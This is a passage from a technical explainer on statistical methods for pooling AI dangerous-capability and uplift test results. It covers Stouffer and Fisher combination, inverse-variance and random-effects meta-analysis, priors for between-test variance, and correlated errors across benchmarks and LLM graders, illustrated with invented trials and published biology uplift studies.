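The last row is a common mistake, or at least an inefficiency. *Interaction between stress and the BDNF Val66Met polymorphism in depression* and *Meta-analysis of the interaction between serotonin transporter promoter variant, stress*, two meta-analyses in psychiatric genetics, both weight by raw sample size. But *z* already grows with the square root of the sample size, so multiplying it by the full sample size counts large studies too heavily. For the same reason, the weight is one over the standard error rather than one over its square, because forming *z* already divides the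 estimate by the standard error once.

The choice of weights hardly matters for three trials of similar size, but it matters more when sizes vary widely. Zaykin simulated eight studies with between 10 and 1,280 observations each, all with the same true effect. For those sizes, equal weights lose as much power as discarding about 36% of the data, and weighting by raw sample size loses as much as discarding about 10%. Weighting by the square root of sample size loses almost no power. With a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations, it detected the effect in 80.7% of simulations at the 5% level, the same rate as a single test on all the raw data. Weighting by one over the standard error did equally well, and it did better than square-root weights when the studies also differed in measurement noise, with a detection rate of 78.4% against 74.3%.

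Zaykin got the highest power by including each study's true effect in its weight, as Lipták's rule says. In practice nobody knows the true effects, and estimating them from the same data makes the test invalid. Each weight is then proportional to that study's own *z*, so *Z* becomes the square root of Σ*z*², which can never be negative. With three tests and no real effect in any of them, *Z* exceeds the one-sided 5% cutoff of 1.645 about 44% of the time. An analyst who allows only positive weights, but picks the most favourable ones after seeing the results, still gets a false alarm about 19% of the time. An analyst who wants the model to look safe can instead pick the weights that make *Z* smallest.

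The analyst has to settle the weights before anyone sees the scores. McKenzie and Brennan ask for the whole synthesis method to be in the protocol. For weights based on standard errors, the analyst can fix only the formula beforehand, because the standard error of a probit difference depends on the observed success rates. Trial B, for example, has the most participants, but its weight is barely larger than Trial A's because its success rates are further from 50%. Weights based on sample size don't depend on the observed success rates, which is a reason to prefer them when the trials are small.

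Weighting by quality is harder to defend. An assessor might reasonably trust one trial more than another because its participants had longer to practise, or because the developer put more work into elicitation. Doubling Trial A's weight in the invented example gives a *Z* of 2.57, while doubling Trial B's gives 2.32. The gap would be larger if the trials disagreed. Unless a rule links a test's features to its weight, nobody can tell whether the assessor doubled B's weight because of its design or its result. A usable rule would list the features and the points for each, and people who had not seen the test results would do the rating. Even then, giving a biased result less weight reduces its influence but does not correct the bias. *Interaction between stress and the BDNF Val66Met polymorphism in depression* followed guidelines that advise against quality weights, and published its quality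 ratings separately for readers to judge. That seems the better default for dangerous-capability tests too, perhaps with a second calculation that leaves out the tests rated worst.

### Fisher's method

The main alternative to Stouffer's method is older. Ronald Fisher proposed multiplying the p-values together in the 1932 edition of his textbook. The one-sided p-values of the invented trials are 0.037, 0.124 and 0.057, and their product is 0.00026. Three random numbers between 0 and 1 often have a small product, so this product is not a p-value and has to be converted to one. If there is no effect, minus twice the sum of the natural logarithms of the p-values follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, a standard distribution for sums of squared normal quantities. Here the statistic is 16.5 with 6 degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is 0.011.

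Both methods find evidence of uplift in the invented data, but they respond very differently to how that evidence is spread:

| Invented z-statistics | Stouffer p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|
| 1.79, 1.15, 1.58 | 0.0045 | 0.011 |
| 4.52, 0, 0 | 0.0045 | 0.00009 |
| 1.79, 1.15, 1.58, −1.50 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Stouffer's method depends only on the sum of the *z* values, so it gives the same p-value whether the evidence is spread across three trials or comes from one. Fisher's p-value is over a hundred times smaller when it all comes from one. The last row adds a fourth trial in which people with AI help did worse. With equal weights, this result cancels much of the earlier evidence under Stouffer's method. Fisher's p-value barely changes, and no fourth result, however bad for the AI group, could raise it above 0.036. *Karl Pearson's Meta-Analysis Revisited* (Owen, 2009) describes this as a general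 difference between the methods. Once the earlier p-values pass Fisher's threshold for the full set, no later result can reverse that, whereas a sufficiently negative *z* value can cancel any finite sum in Stouffer's method.

Published comparisons of methods for combining test results appear to conflict. According to Cousins, a 1978 survey of methods used in psychology concluded that adding *z* values was the most useful method across the widest range of conditions. In the same year, Koziol and Perlman wrote that it was "difficult to recommend the inverse normal procedure [Stouffer's method] in any circumstance". In their 1985 textbook, Hedges and Olkin preferred Fisher's method when the analyst has no particular alternative hypothesis in mind. Whitlock's simulations in 2005 favoured weighted Stouffer, and Chen's in 2011 favoured a weighted relative of Fisher's method. Zaykin traced much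 of the disagreement between Whitlock and Chen to the weights. Both had weighted the *z* values by sample size, and the advantage Chen had found almost disappeared when the weights were the square root of sample size.

The rest of the disagreement has a mathematical explanation. Allan Birnbaum proved in 1954 that every sensible way of combining p-values is the best one for some pattern of real effects. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) works out which pattern suits which method. Stouffer's method is the most powerful test possible if each *z* is normal and real effects shift them all by the same amount. The weighted version is the most powerful when the tests share one true effect but differ in precision, and each weight is one over the standard error. (The paper prints the variance of the weighted sum as Σ*w*, but it should be Σ*w*².) Fisher's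 method is best for data that are always positive and become larger when there is an effect, such as waiting times. Koziol and Perlman were studying chi-squared statistics, which have no direction, so it isn't surprising that they saw no use for a method that relies on it.

Results on real data are similar. Lyu and colleagues wanted to detect surges of COVID-19 without making hospitals share their counts. Each site tested its own numbers for a rise, and the researchers combined the p-values and compared the resulting alerts with those from the full counts. They set each method so that 90% of its alerts were correct. For hospital admissions, which came in large counts from a few sites, Stouffer's method caught 95% of the true alerts and Fisher's caught 71%. For insurance claims, which came in small counts from many counties, Fisher's caught 76% and Stouffer's caught 65%. Adding weights improved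 all four figures but didn't change which method did better on each dataset.

Fisher's method also suits success rates near zero. *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (2025) simulated sets of 100 small tests, each checking whether a success rate had fallen below a known level. When that level was 90%, Fisher's method came close to the best possible test. Detecting a fall in successes from 90% is the same problem as detecting a rise in failures from 10%, so Fisher's method should also do well at detecting a rise in successes from a low rate. Many dangerous tasks have a low base rate of success, although an uplift trial has to estimate that rate from its comparison group.

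Stouffer's method is the natural choice for a handful of uplift trials with moderate success rates, because AI help that works at all will probably work in the same direction on related tasks. Fisher's method is better when the concern is that a model might be dangerous in one respect and harmless in the others. An assessor could reasonably want both, but has to say beforehand which one will determine the conclusion, because reporting the smaller p-value amounts to choosing the method after seeing the results.

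If the original data are available, combining them may be better than combining test statistics. Zaykin's simulations show that combining test statistics loses little when each test measures a single effect. But *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (Vuursteen, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss can be large when each trial's many outcomes are compressed into one number. With 16 such trials, pooling the full data reduces the smallest detectable squared effect to roughly a sixteenth of what one trial can detect, while combining the 16 summary statistics reduces it only to about a quarter.

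### Can one extreme result decide everything?

Young and Kindzierski (2021), in *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust*, argue that a single extreme study can overwhelm a combined p-value, and that extreme studies are often wrong. They re-examined a meta-analysis of 34 studies on air pollution and heart attacks. By multiplying the numbers of outcomes, pollutants, time lags and possible sets of control variables, they estimated that the median study allowed 12,288 different analyses. A team with that many options can find a tiny p-value where there is no effect, and this error then carries over into the combined p-value. They add that fraud can also produce false p-values that have this effect.

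The point about arithmetic is correct and applies to both methods, though to different degrees. Suppose two of three trials show no effect (*z* = 0). Fisher's method still gives a significant result at the one-sided 5% level if the third trial has a p-value below about 0.007. Stouffer's method with equal weights requires a p-value below about 0.002. Reporting the best of several snapshots, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 5, makes a p-value this low more likely to arise by chance.

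One way to require more agreement between tests is Karl Pearson's method, which works like Fisher's but uses one minus each p-value, making it most sensitive to the weakest result. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (2023) considers it for drug approval, where regulators usually want two trials that each have a one-sided p-value below 0.025. At the same overall error rate, Pearson's method can give a significant result only if both p-values are below 0.035, while Fisher's gives one whenever either is below about 0.00006, regardless of the other. One weak trial can therefore block a finding under Pearson's method. That may be acceptable for drugs, but in danger tests one badly run test could hide real evidence of uplift in the others.

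Most analysts instead keep the method and check how much each study affects the result. *Meta-analysis of the interaction between serotonin transporter promoter variant, stress* recalculated *Z* after removing each study in turn. In the invented example, *Z* is 1.93 without Trial A, 2.38 without Trial B and 2.08 without Trial C. All three values pass a one-sided 5% test, so significance on that test doesn't depend on any single trial. Without Trial A, however, the result would just miss the two-sided cutoff of 1.96. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) recommend such checks for any influential decision in a meta-analysis, which would include the choice of weights.

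Young and Kindzierski also quote the more optimistic view of Head and colleagues, who searched the scientific literature in 2015 for signs of selective analysis. Head and colleagues found it widespread but thought that it probably does not greatly change the conclusions of meta-analyses, because its effect is small compared with the real effects under study. Young and Kindzierski reply that very small p-values can themselves result from selection or fraud. Nobody has measured how much selection there is in AI tests, so neither position settles the matter for them. Removing one test at a time will expose a lone outlier, but not a bias that all the tests share. As Young and Kindzierski point out, one bad study can also distort a weighted average of effect sizes, though a reader can at least see that its estimate is far from the rest.

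### What a significant *Z* establishes

Stouffer's method tests the joint null hypothesis that AI help has no effect in any of the trials. Rejecting it supports the claim that there is an effect in at least one trial. For the invented data, rejection does not show that the model helps with all three tasks, or with any particular one. The second row of the table above has exactly the same *Z* as the original data, even though all its evidence comes from a single trial.

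Stouffer's method supports a slightly stronger statement than Fisher's. Its *Z* is centred on the weighted sum of the true effects, each divided by its standard error, so a large positive *Z* is evidence that this sum is above zero. If it is, the benefit of AI help in some trials outweighs any harm in others, on that scale. A significant result from Fisher's method is compatible with a model that helps on one task and hinders on several.

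Neither method gives the size of the effect, because every *z* depends on both the effect size and the sample size. With a hundred times as many participants, the invented trials would give the same *Z* if every probit difference were a tenth as large. In Trial A, that would mean success rates of about 51% and 49% instead of 60% and 40%. A safety team would probably treat those results very differently, but the p-value would be 0.0045 in both cases. *Blood circulating cell-free mitochondrial DNA as a potential biomarker* reports that it could not calculate the usual measures of how much its studies disagree because it lacked effect sizes.

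A *Z* near zero is no more reassuring than the high p-value in Hong and colleagues' trial. Pooling can also produce a *Z* near zero when help on one task cancels harm on another.

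## Estimating the size of an effect from several tests

To estimate the size of an effect, an analyst averages the probit differences themselves, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose two trials estimate the same true effect with standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the first gets a share *a* of the weight. The variance of the average is *a*²*s*₁² + (1 − *a*)²*s*₂², which is smallest when the shares are proportional to 1/*s*₁² and 1/*s*₂². The same holds for any number of independent trials. One over the squared standard error is the inverse-variance weight, and with *d* for a trial's probit difference, the formulas are:

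pooled difference = Σ(*d*/*s*²) / Σ(1/*s*²)

standard error = 1 / √Σ(1/*s*²)

| Invented trial | Probit difference | Squared standard error | Weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.507 | 0.0804 | 12.4 | 36% |
| B | 0.317 | 0.0756 | 13.2 | 38% |
| C | 0.524 | 0.1103 | 9.1 | 26% |

For the invented trials, the pooled difference is 0.44 with a standard error of 0.17, so the 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.77. It excludes zero, which none of the three separate intervals did.

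How much an effect of 0.44 would raise the success rate depends on how many people succeed without AI. It would raise a rate of 50% to 67%, a rate of 10% to 20%, and a rate of 1% to 3%. Across the interval, the 10% rate would rise to between 12% and 31%.

The pooled difference divided by its standard error is Stouffer's *Z* with weights of one over the standard error. To see this, write *z* = *d*/*s* and *w* = 1/*s*. Then *d*/*s*² = *wz* and 1/*s*² = *w*², so

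pooled difference / standard error = Σ(*d*/*s*²) / √Σ(1/*s*²) = Σ*wz* / √Σ*w*²

Both calculations give 2.59 for the invented data. An analyst who has the probit differences therefore loses nothing by pooling them, and gets an estimate and an interval as well as a p-value.

Inverse-variance weighting gives the most weight to tasks of middling difficulty, because the standard error of a probit is smallest when the success rate is near 50%. With the same number of participants, Trial B's weight would have been 6.2, less than half as much, if its success rates had been 10% and 4% instead of 30% and 20%. This can be a drawback for danger tests because a safety team may care most about the hardest tasks. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* raises a further concern about small studies, whose variances are imprecise and may be correlated with their estimates.

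### Common-effect and random-effects models

The calculation so far uses a common-effect model (often called a fixed-effect model), which assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance. A random-effects model lets the true effect differ from trial to trial. *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies* uses the standard version, in which the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and each observed effect varies around its own true effect with variance *s*². The variance of an observed effect around μ is therefore *s*² + τ².

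τ² is the between-test variance. Its square root, τ, is easier to read because it has the same unit as the effects. If μ is 0.4 and τ is 0.2, about 95% of tasks have a true effect between 0 and 0.8.

The usual check for differences in true effects starts with Cochran's *Q*, the weighted sum of squared distances from the common-effect average:

*Q* = Σ(*d* − pooled difference)² / *s*²

If all *k* trials share one true effect, *Q* follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is *k* − 1. For the three invented trials, *Q* is 0.32, well below the mean of 2 expected from chance alone.

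Suppose Trial C's results were reversed, so that 15 of 30 people succeeded with AI and 21 of 30 without it. Its probit difference becomes −0.52, and *Q* rises to 6.07 (p = 0.048). The common-effect average falls to 0.17, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.50.

I² is the share of the variation that exceeds what chance would produce, (*Q* − (*k* − 1))/*Q*, or zero if that is negative. Here it is (6.07 − 2)/6.07, or 67%. The oldest common estimate of τ², from DerSimonian and Laird, divides the same excess by a quantity that depends on the weights:

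τ² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w* − Σ*w*²/Σ*w*), where *w* = 1/*s*²

For the altered data, τ² is 4.07/22.9 = 0.178, so τ is 0.42. The analyst then averages again with weights of 1/(*s*² + τ²), which gives a mean of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.30 and an interval from −0.46 to 0.71. Adding the same τ² to every *s*² makes the weights more equal. Trial C's share rises from 26% to 31%, so the mean moves further towards its result.

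Arredondo Montero's tutorial on these statistics explains that *Q* is for detecting variation, I² gives the proportion of it beyond chance, and τ² gives the amount. People often misread I² as an amount. If the altered trials had ten times as many participants and the same τ of 0.42, I² would be about 95% instead of 67%, even though AI help would vary across tasks just as much.

The two models give more similar answers when the variation between results is moderate. Cochrane, which produces the standard handbook for medical reviews, teaches the models with a set of trials. The interval for the pooled odds ratio is 0.72 to 1.32 under the common-effect model and 0.68 to 1.35 under the random-effects model.

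### The prediction interval

A confidence interval for μ covers the average effect. A safety team may care more about the next task, one that nobody has tested. The prediction interval covers the likely true effect there, so it has to include both the uncertainty about μ and the spread around it:

mean ± 1.96 × √(τ² + squared standard error of the mean)

For the altered invented data, the prediction interval is 0.12 ± 1.01, or −0.89 to 1.14. If half of people succeed at a new task without AI, the predicted success rate with AI is between 19% and 87%. Deeks and colleagues recommend prediction intervals to show how much studies differ, and this one shows it more clearly than an I² of 67%.

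The prediction interval is only as reliable as the estimate of τ². Cochrane's *Demonstration of new random-effects methods in RevMan*, a guide to its review software, notes that the prediction interval equals the confidence interval when τ² is zero. This happens with the original invented data, where *Q* is below 2 and the estimate of τ² is therefore zero. The prediction for a fourth task is 0.11 to 0.77, the same as for the average. An analyst who reported this interval would be claiming to know, from three small trials, that AI helps equally with every task of this kind.

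### Why three or four tests are not enough to estimate τ²

Three trials contain only two independent comparisons between effects, and chance error makes both imprecise. Suppose the true τ across tasks is 0.3, which would be large relative to an average effect of 0.44. With trials the same size as the invented ones, *Q* would reach significance at the 5% level only about 23% of the time, and the estimate of τ² would be exactly zero about 39% of the time.

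The standard confidence interval for τ, which contains all the values compatible with the observed scatter, shows the same thing. For the original invented data, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.66, so even three results that agree this well are compatible with variation larger than the average effect. For the altered data, it runs from 0 to about 3.4. A τ of 3.4 would mean that AI help makes some tasks nearly certain to succeed and others nearly impossible, which is not credible.

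Ordinary random-effects intervals are calculated as if the estimate of τ² were the true value, so they leave out the uncertainty in that estimate. According to Williams et al. (2018), when there are few studies, intervals that should contain the true mean 95% of the time may do so only 80-odd percent of the time. *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* (Seide, Röver and Friede, 2019) also starts from the poor performance of the standard methods in this situation.

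Changing the estimator helps a little, but it can't make up for information missing from the trials. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that the DerSimonian-Laird method tends to underestimate τ². Cochrane's *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan* explains that Cochrane's software now uses restricted maximum likelihood by default. For the altered invented data, this method gives 0.19 instead of 0.18.

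### Small-sample corrections

The best-known correction is the Hartung-Knapp method, which Sidik and Jonkman also proposed. It rescales the standard error of the mean to match the observed scatter of the results, and it replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 2.26 for ten trials, 3.18 for four, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two.

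With the altered invented data, the corrected interval is −1.21 to 1.46, more than twice as wide as the ordinary one. It reflects the uncertainty accurately but is too wide to be of much use. The corresponding prediction interval is −2.13 to 2.38, which would take a success rate of 50% to anywhere between 2% and 99%.

With the original data, the correction has the opposite effect. The three estimates lie so close together that rescaling cuts the standard error from 0.17 to 0.07. Even with the multiplier of 4.30, the interval is 0.15 to 0.73, narrower than the uncorrected one because three small trials happen to agree. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) discusses a modified version meant to prevent such counterintuitive results, which never lets the rescaling reduce the standard error. The interval then becomes −0.29 to 1.17, which includes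 zero.

Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017) conclude in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis* that the modification may be a suitable replacement for the standard method, but that analysts should be ready to defend it and should report more conventional results alongside it. This advice seems right for dangerous-capability tests, because the choice of interval can make the same three trials look conclusive or inconclusive.

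### Informative priors

A Bayesian analyst instead begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of τ are plausible before seeing the data, and then updates it with the trial results. Röver (2016) notes that a substantial fraction of medical meta-analyses include three studies or fewer. With so few studies, the data add little information about τ, so the analyst has to choose the prior carefully.

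A common prior for τ is the half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. It makes small values of τ most likely and very large ones nearly impossible. *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation* (2020) uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 for the logarithm of a risk ratio, which puts 95% of the probability on values of τ below 0.98. A scale of 0.5 would mean something different on the probit scale, since a probit unit is larger than a logit unit, so the table below also includes a tighter prior. Both Bayesian rows assume no prior knowledge of the average effect.

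| Method | Original invented data | With Trial C reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 0.44 (0.11 to 0.77) | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) |
| Random effects, uncorrected | 0.44 (0.11 to 0.77) | 0.12 (−0.46 to 0.71) |
| Hartung-Knapp | 0.44 (0.15 to 0.73) | 0.12 (−1.21 to 1.46) |
| Modified Hartung-Knapp | 0.44 (−0.29 to 1.17) | 0.12 (−1.21 to 1.46) |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.25 | 0.44 (0.04 to 0.84) | 0.14 (−0.34 to 0.61) |
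| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 0.44 (−0.05 to 0.94) | 0.13 (−0.56 to 0.79) |

The estimate for the original data is the same in every row, but the interval excludes zero in four rows and includes it in two. Switching from one reasonable prior to another is enough to change whether the interval includes zero. The Bayesian intervals still seem the most sensible of the six, because they don't assume that τ is zero and they give little weight to a τ of 3. The analyst has to state the prior in advance and show the result under at least one other prior.

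An assessor may still have reason to pool three tests that disagree. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* argues that refusing to calculate does not remove the variation, and that a verbal summary of very different studies can be just as difficult and perhaps more subjective. A panel faces the same problem when it judges a model's risk from mixed scores.

### A meta-analysis of one trial

Data from a single trial contain no information about τ, which measures how much the effect varies between studies. In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024) argue that the usual practice is therefore overconfident, because researchers report the uncertainty within their study and then treat the result as if it held everywhere, which amounts to assuming that τ is zero. They propose using a prior for τ estimated from 1,635 existing medical meta-analyses.

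A later reanalysis applied their method to a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had asked software developers to fix issues in open-source projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. In results published in July 2025, the developers took 19% longer with AI, which surprised both forecasters and the developers themselves. The reanalysis used the logarithm of the time ratio, which is estimated at about 0.17 with a standard error of 0.08.

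The prior for τ came from two collections of earlier trials. One held 276 medical meta-analyses, with a typical τ of about 0.22. The other held only six meta-analyses in economics, with a typical τ of about 0.31. A third version used a weak prior that allowed almost any plausible value. The 95% intervals for the change in completion time were:

| Source of the prior for τ | Average effect across studies | Effect in a new study | Probability that AI slows work on average |
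|---|---|---|---|
| Medical trials | −37% to +132% | −58% to +230% | 79% |
| Economics trials | −56% to +193% | −71% to +351% | 72% |
| Weak prior | −66% to +247% | −87% to +863% | 66% |

The result for the developers in METR's trial hardly changed under the medical prior. They were between 2% and 39% slower. The reanalysis casts doubt on extending that result to developers in general. On its figures, the trial is compatible with either a large average slowdown or a large average speed-up, even for the AI tools of early 2025.

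The wide intervals come almost entirely from the prior, and there are reasons to doubt that prior. The economics version is based on only six meta-analyses. The earlier trials also measured outcomes in other units, so a τ of 0.22 there may not correspond to 0.22 in the logarithm of completion time. The reanalysis suggests that the true variation could be even larger, because AI might only assist with some tasks but do others outright. An analyst can also narrow the intervals by borrowing more information from earlier research. When the medical prior included how widely average effects vary between treatments, the interval for the average effect shrank to between −29% and +70%.

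None of this justifies assuming that τ is zero, which is also a prior, and a much stronger one. An uplift trial on one dangerous task with one group of novices has the same problem, and developers' reports seldom quantify it.

An analyst can use the same statistical model to carry evidence forward from one trial to the next. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (2025) shows that a single earlier trial is enough to build a sensible prior for a new one. *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation* applies the idea to two trials of fetal monitoring, to improve the estimate for the more recent one. The recent trial's own result kept at least 72.5% of the weight with a half-normal prior of scale 0.5, and at least 78.7% with a scale of 1.0. A developer could use an uplift trial on last year's AI model in the same way, although the older result may be less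 relevant because AI models change faster than fetal monitoring technology.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Two biology studies from 2026 show what researchers do in practice. The first is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Its five tasks together imitate the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. People in the AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had unlimited attempts. The success counts follow from the rates and differences that Hong and colleagues report:

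| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | Probit difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 63 of 77 | 59 of 76 | 1.05 | 0.15 (0.23) |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 | 0.36 (0.21) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 0.85 | −0.11 (0.24) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 | 1.54 | 0.27 (0.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 1.58 | 0.25 (0.29) |

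The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant. A slightly smaller share of the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2% against 6.6%).

Hong and colleagues' pooled model is a hierarchical Bayesian logistic regression, which works on the log-odds scale. Like a random-effects model, it treats the effect of AI on each task as a draw from a shared distribution, so each task's estimate moves part of the way towards the average. It also gives each participant a skill level, since someone who is good at one task is probably good at others. The researchers converted the results into risk ratios. For a new task of the same kind, the model predicts that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.

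The researchers compared four models by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The hierarchical model with participant skill scored −309.0 (higher is better), and a version that estimated each task separately scored −310.8. Without participant skill, the scores fell to −362.7 and −364.9. Allowing for differences between people therefore greatly improved the predictions, while sharing information across tasks made almost no difference. Sharing would be expected to help little if five tasks are too few to show how much the effect of AI varies.

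Inverse-variance pooling, the method of this section, gives a similar result. The pooled estimate from the five probit differences is 0.19, with a standard error of 0.11 and an interval from −0.02 to 0.40. *Q* is 2.4, below its expected value of 4, so the estimate of τ² is zero. But the standard error is too small, because the same people attempted all five tasks and the formula treats them as five separate groups. Hong and colleagues' skill term accounts for this overlap.

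A pooled difference of 0.19 would also produce different risk ratios on different tasks. It would raise the internet group's 12% success rate in producing the virus to 16%, a ratio of 1.35, and its 55% success rate in growing cells to 63%, a ratio of only 1.13. The risk ratio of 1.42 therefore depends partly on how hard the tasks were. Hong and colleagues conclude that the upper limit of 2.62 likely rules out larger effects on a typical task, which is reasonable for the tasks and models tested. They warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and specialised biology tools have since appeared.

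Success counts also leave out partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and estimated, separately for each task, the probability that AI users got further. These probabilities ranged from 81% to 96%. People growing cells with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

### The study of novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect. In the study, 57 novices worked on computer-based biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long coding or design task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants with AI could use several leading models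 together.

The study combined the results from all the sets into one odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. An odds ratio is not a ratio of accuracies, so the abstract's claim that novices were 4.16 times more accurate is incorrect. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. On the probit scale, the difference is about 0.7.

AI users did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the long virology task, where they averaged 0.53 against 0.58 for the comparison group. Everyone had received the key research paper for that task, so there was less for AI to find. The scores on two other sets show how much the choice of scale matters:

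| Question set | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio | Probit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.277 | 0.051 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| Work with human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.104 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 1.04 |

AI helped considerably more with the first set than with the second when the effect is measured as a ratio, but it helped equally with both on the probit scale. A random-effects model on that scale would therefore estimate no variation between the two sets.

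The interval around 4.16 deserves some caution. Only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets, so the result depends heavily on those ten, however many questions each of them answered. They also alternated between conditions in a fixed rather than random order.

Both studies used AI models from about the same period, yet the probit difference is about 0.19 for laboratory work and about 0.7 for computer work. A random-effects average would fall near the middle, so it would not describe the effect on either kind of work.

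## When test results are independent, and what happens when they are not

The pooling formulas assume that the tests are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated, given the model's true performance on each test. A test's error is the gap between the score it produced and the average score over many repeats with fresh questions, participants and graders. If two tests are independent, knowing the error on one doesn't help predict the error on the other.

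Results from two tests of the same model can still be independent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that scores on different benchmarks rise together across models, but that is a relationship between true performances. For one model, the true performances are fixed, and only the luck varies. If different people wrote the two tests from different material, a question set that happens to suit the model doesn't make the agent task any easier.

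Conversely, two organisations can produce dependent results without any contact, for example by giving the same question set to the same model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides the error in a score into luck in which questions are in the set and luck in how the model answers them. In its example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance of a single run. Both organisations share that part of the error, so their errors have a correlation of 1/3. If each organisation instead asks every question ten times and averages the scores, most of the luck in the answers cancels and the correlation rises to 0.83. Each result is then more precise, but the second adds less information to the first.

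This calculation depends on the target quantity, which is what a test result is meant to estimate. If the target is the model's success rate on those particular questions, the choice of questions causes no error and the two runs are independent. But a danger assessment usually concerns the model's wider ability, so the choice of questions is a source of error.

### Where shared errors come from

Near-duplicate questions are the easiest source of dependence to measure. GSM-Symbolic, a school maths benchmark, produces many versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers in a template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from it and recorded how much one model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points with ten versions of each of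 ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

A model that can solve one version of a template can usually solve the others, and Qiu estimated the correlation between versions at about 0.74. With *m* questions from each source and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the questions were independent. This factor is called the design effect. With 10 versions of each template, it is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Questions in two biology sets based on the same few laboratory protocols could also be correlated, both within each set and between them.

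Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. For score differences between closely ranked models, the median correlation within a subject was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. Correlation also affects safety tests. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) found that, for prompts designed to make models misbehave, counting every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

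Shared participants have a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator gives one group a chatbot and another the same model with extra software, and compares both with a single group that has only the internet. If the internet group happens to be unusually weak, AI will look helpful in both comparisons. With equal group sizes and similar success rates, half the variance of each comparison comes from the internet group, so the correlation is 0.5. Making that group four times as large reduces the correlation to 0.2. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* had to correct for this because all its tumour studies used the same data on normal breast tissue.

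In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the same people attempted all five tasks. If the people randomly assigned to the AI group happen to be slightly more capable, that group will tend to do better on every task. The correlation between the results for two tasks is therefore roughly the correlation between a person's success on one task and their success on the other.

Graders are harder to keep separate, because evaluators increasingly use language models to mark answers. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites evidence that such graders favour longer answers and models from their own family. Two tests with the same grader share these tendencies, and choosing graders from different companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their mistakes.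 GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern for accuracy, but saw little difference between same-company and cross-company pairs of frontier judges. Switching to another kind of automated judge may not make errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models tended to make mistakes in the same places.

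Repeated runs on the same questions are also not independent. In Miller's example, counting ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 separate observations gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points instead of the correct 3.2. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated answers about the same item in every model and prompt condition it examined.

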